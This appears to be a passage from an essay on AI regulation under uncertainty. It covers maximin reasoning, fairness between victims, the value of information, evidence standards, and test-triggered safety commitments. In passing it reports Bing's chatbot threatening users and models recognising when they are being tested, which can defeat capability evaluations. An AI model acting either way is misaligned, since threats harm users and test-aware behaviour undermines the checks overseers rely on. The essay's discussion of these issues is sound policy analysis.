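In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to leave people worse off. He makes exceptions when the worst outcome is fairly likely or so bad that avoiding it is worth the cost, but in those cases expected value reasoning leads to the same choice. He also makes exceptions for fat tails, as in Weitzman's argument, and for Knightian uncertainty.

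For Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein builds on conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set out. Maximin makes most sense when nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is one we could hardly accept, and we care little about what we would give up to avoid it. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. A permanent halt to AI fails the third condition, because we would give up a great deal. A requirement that companies keep a working way to shut down their systems meets the conditions much more easily, but as Sunstein notes, nobody needs a special rule to justify avoiding a possible catastrophe when we would give up almost nothing.

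His best objection to using maximin more widely is that dangers compete for money. Suppose a country faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser disasters, some of them 90% likely. It can eliminate any one of them, but only at a high price. If it follows maximin, it will spend its money on the catastrophes and may have nothing left for the lesser disasters, even the very likely ones. Critics of AI doom have a similar fear, which would be reasonable if governments really followed maximin.

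Sunstein also points out that earlier writers used nuclear power and genetically modified crops as leading cases for maximin, and that both examples now look badly out of date. Even so, he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be unwise. He includes AI among his examples. His conclusion leaves the reader to judge whether waiting is unwise.

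### Fairness between victims

In August 2010 a mine collapsed in Chile and trapped 33 men underground. The rescue cost roughly $20 million, or about $600,000 per miner. Spending the money on safer roads might have saved more lives, but few people think Chile should have done that and left the miners to die. Many of us likewise prefer A, which helps particular patients, to B, which only gives everybody a slightly better chance of surviving.

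One defence of this feeling is that we should compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up. Without A, each of the 500 patients dies. At the break-even point, B improves each person's chance of survival by about 6 in 100 million, which is similar to the risk of dying on a short car journey. Each patient has more to gain from A than anyone has to gain from B, so on this view the foundation should choose A, no matter how many people B would help.

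But the same reasoning would lead us to choose A even if B could eliminate a 3% chance of extinction. Each person's chance of survival would rise by three percentage points, which is still much less than a patient gains from certain rescue. We would be accepting 246 million expected deaths to prevent 500. The comparison also leaves out the fact that, if the catastrophe happened, each victim would lose as much as a patient who isn't rescued.

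If A prevents wrongful refusals next year, nobody yet knows which patients it will save either. Perhaps five million people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying without it. Their risk is still much more concentrated than the extra risk that everyone faces without B.

A more moderate approach is to give extra weight to people AI is harming now, particularly if they were already badly off. If the foundation counted each of A's deaths twice, *d* would have to exceed about 12 in 100 million instead of 6; if it counted them ten times, about 61 in 100 million. That could change the decision, but people's estimates of *d* can easily differ by a factor of 1,000, so the weighting may matter less than the evidence about the research.

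Fairness is more useful for deciding who should pay. If courts and regulators make insurers pay for their own wrongful refusals, the patients don't have to compete with safety research for a foundation's budget.

Governments could also guarantee everyone a minimum before weighing present harms against speculative risks. In experiments Sunstein describes, most people wanted to distribute goods so that the average was as high as possible, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. By analogy, a government could ensure that anyone can appeal to a human against an automated decision, then use expected value to divide the rest of its budget. It would still have to decide how generous the minimum should be.

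### The value of learning first

The foundation could spend part of its money finding out what *d* is. Suppose again that *d* is equally likely to be 0 or 12 in 100 million. Without any more information, C is best and prevents 546 expected deaths. A perfect study would improve on this as follows:

1. Half the time, the study would show that *d* is 0. The foundation would choose A and prevent 500 deaths.
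2. Half the time, it would show that *d* is 12 in 100 million. The foundation would choose B and prevent 984 expected deaths.
3. The average is 742, which is 196 more than C would prevent.

Economists call that improvement the value of information. If the programmes shrink in proportion to their budgets, the foundation would gain from the study as long as it cost less than about $26 million.

Real studies make mistakes. This table shows what a less reliable study would be worth, before subtracting its cost:

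| How often the study is right | Expected deaths prevented | Gain over choosing C now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 742 | 196 |
| 80% | 644 | 98 |
| 60% | 548 | 2 |
| 55% | 546 | 0 |

A study that is right 55% of the time provides some evidence, but it is worth nothing here because the foundation would choose C whatever the study found. So before paying for more research, it helps to ask which result would change the decision. For example, another trial of whether chatbots help novices in a biology lab is worth a lot to a company that would relax its safeguards after one result and tighten them after another, but much less to one that would keep the same safeguards either way.

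While the foundation waits for the study, patients may die, and the research may come too late to affect how companies build the next systems. Even a perfect, free study is worth waiting for only if the delay reduces the good the foundation could have done by less than about 26%.

We can sometimes prepare for a harm while we are still learning about it. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In 2026, AI company employees asked the US government for something similar, the means to slow AI development if necessary. If such a system cost $1 billion and would save $50 billion in an emergency, it would be worth building as long as the chance of needing it was more than 2%.

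### The evidence dilemma

Governments usually have to make decisions about AI before the studies they want are finished, because AI systems change quickly and evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the evidence dilemma. Their report, which covered research published before December 2025, was partly out of date by June 2026.

People on both sides of the dilemma claim to want policy based on evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses several recent calls for a high standard of proof. When Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic AI risks, he said that regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt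 "highly committal policy".

Opponents of regulation also demand evidence of present harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who called efforts against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because there wasn't "massive evidence" of such discrimination. Critics who reject rules on catastrophic risks for lack of evidence should expect companies to use the same argument against rules on bias.

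Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group, but the model may still associate that group with worse things in subtler ways. And there is no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens.

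They also compare today's debate with campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used calls for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more proof, but it doesn't show that the evidence about AI is as strong as the evidence about smoking was in 1965.

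Their most useful distinction is between substantive rules, which limit what companies may do with their AI systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to put off a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because labels produce information.

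They list 15 process measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States only one, a government AI institute.

Such rules may also discourage companies from avoiding bad news. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that businesses should be careful about what their engineers write down, because an opposing lawyer could use an email about a design flaw in court. Without a legal duty to look for dangers and record them, a company may be safer from lawsuits if it doesn't look.

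The disagreement with Bommasani's group is narrower than it first appears. "Highly committal policy" presumably means bans and other heavy restrictions, not a duty to report accidents. Their essay also supported a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in any of them. Casper and Bommasani both later helped to write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. (Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the essay's 17 authors had business ties that it didn't disclose. That matters when judging how much to trust the authors, but it doesn't make their argument wrong.)

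*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts predictions based on technical methods and historical experience as evidence, along with harms that people have already observed. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. If governments accepted only observed harm as evidence, they could never act against a risk of extinction. But a prediction from well-tested chemistry deserves more trust than one about machines that nobody has built.

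### Matching the evidence to the action

One sensible compromise is to require more evidence for a measure the more it costs and the harder it is to reverse. A rough scale might look like this:

| Measure | Cost | How easy to reverse | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make companies report serious accidents | Low | Easy | A plausible way for AI to cause serious harm |
| Let outsiders test the most capable models | Moderate | Easy | Laboratory results or limited incidents |
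| Suspend an insurer's claims system | Moderate | Easy | An audit that finds many wrongful refusals |
| Forbid publication of certain models' weights | High | Fairly easy | Repeated tests showing substantial help with weapons or attacks |
| Halt development of more capable AI | Very high | Hard | Strong evidence of a near danger that a halt would reduce |

People will disagree about where particular measures belong. A halt that ended automatically after six months, for instance, would be easier to reverse than a permanent one, so a government could justify it on weaker evidence. Expiry dates have the same effect on most other restrictions, though they are of little use if officials always renew the restrictions.

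Companies' decisions belong on a similar scale. A company that gives 1,000 customers access to a model on its own servers can withdraw that access if something goes wrong. It can't withdraw the weights once it has published them, so it should need stronger evidence of safety before doing so. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that those who want restrictions carry the burden of proof, because anyone who wants to take an irreversible step that endangers others carries some of that burden too.

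### Commitments triggered by tests

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also ask governments to make policy more responsive to new evidence. One way is to decide in advance how to respond to a given test result. A company might promise to withhold any model that can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon until it has safeguards that work. A regulator could do the same for a present harm by committing to suspend any claims system that wrongly refuses more than 2% of patients.

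Such a commitment lets people who disagree about the future agree on a policy now. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to help make weapons can accept the rule because they expect it never to apply, and someone who expects that ability next year can accept it because the response will be ready. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve.

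A commitment of this kind is only as reliable as its test for dangerous abilities. If the test catches such an ability 80% of the time, and companies use it on five dangerous models, there is a 67% chance that it will miss at least one. It may miss more if models recognise that they are being tested, as they now often do.

The wording of a company's safety commitment also affects what it must do when a test result is unclear. A company that promises to add safeguards once a test proves a model is dangerous can still release the model without them. If it promises to add safeguards unless a test shows the model is safe, it has to add them. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help with biological weapons took this more cautious approach.

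A company can also withdraw a safety commitment. In its original policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with them. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

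One reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops while its rivals continue loses money and influence, and somebody else builds the dangerous system anyway. But companies are most likely to face close competition when their models are becoming powerful enough to trigger a pause, so a promise that allows an exception for competition is least reliable when people need it most.

The promise would be easier to keep if companies agreed to pause together, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed something close to this seven months later. Companies would need a way to check on one another, and an agreement among competitors to slow down can lead to a lawsuit, as it did in 2026. Governments could instead write the conditions into law and have independent testers decide when a model has met them. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to require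 some of the practices that companies had adopted voluntarily. A company can't cancel a law the way it can cancel a pledge, but legislators can postpone one, as the EU did with its rules on high-risk uses of AI.
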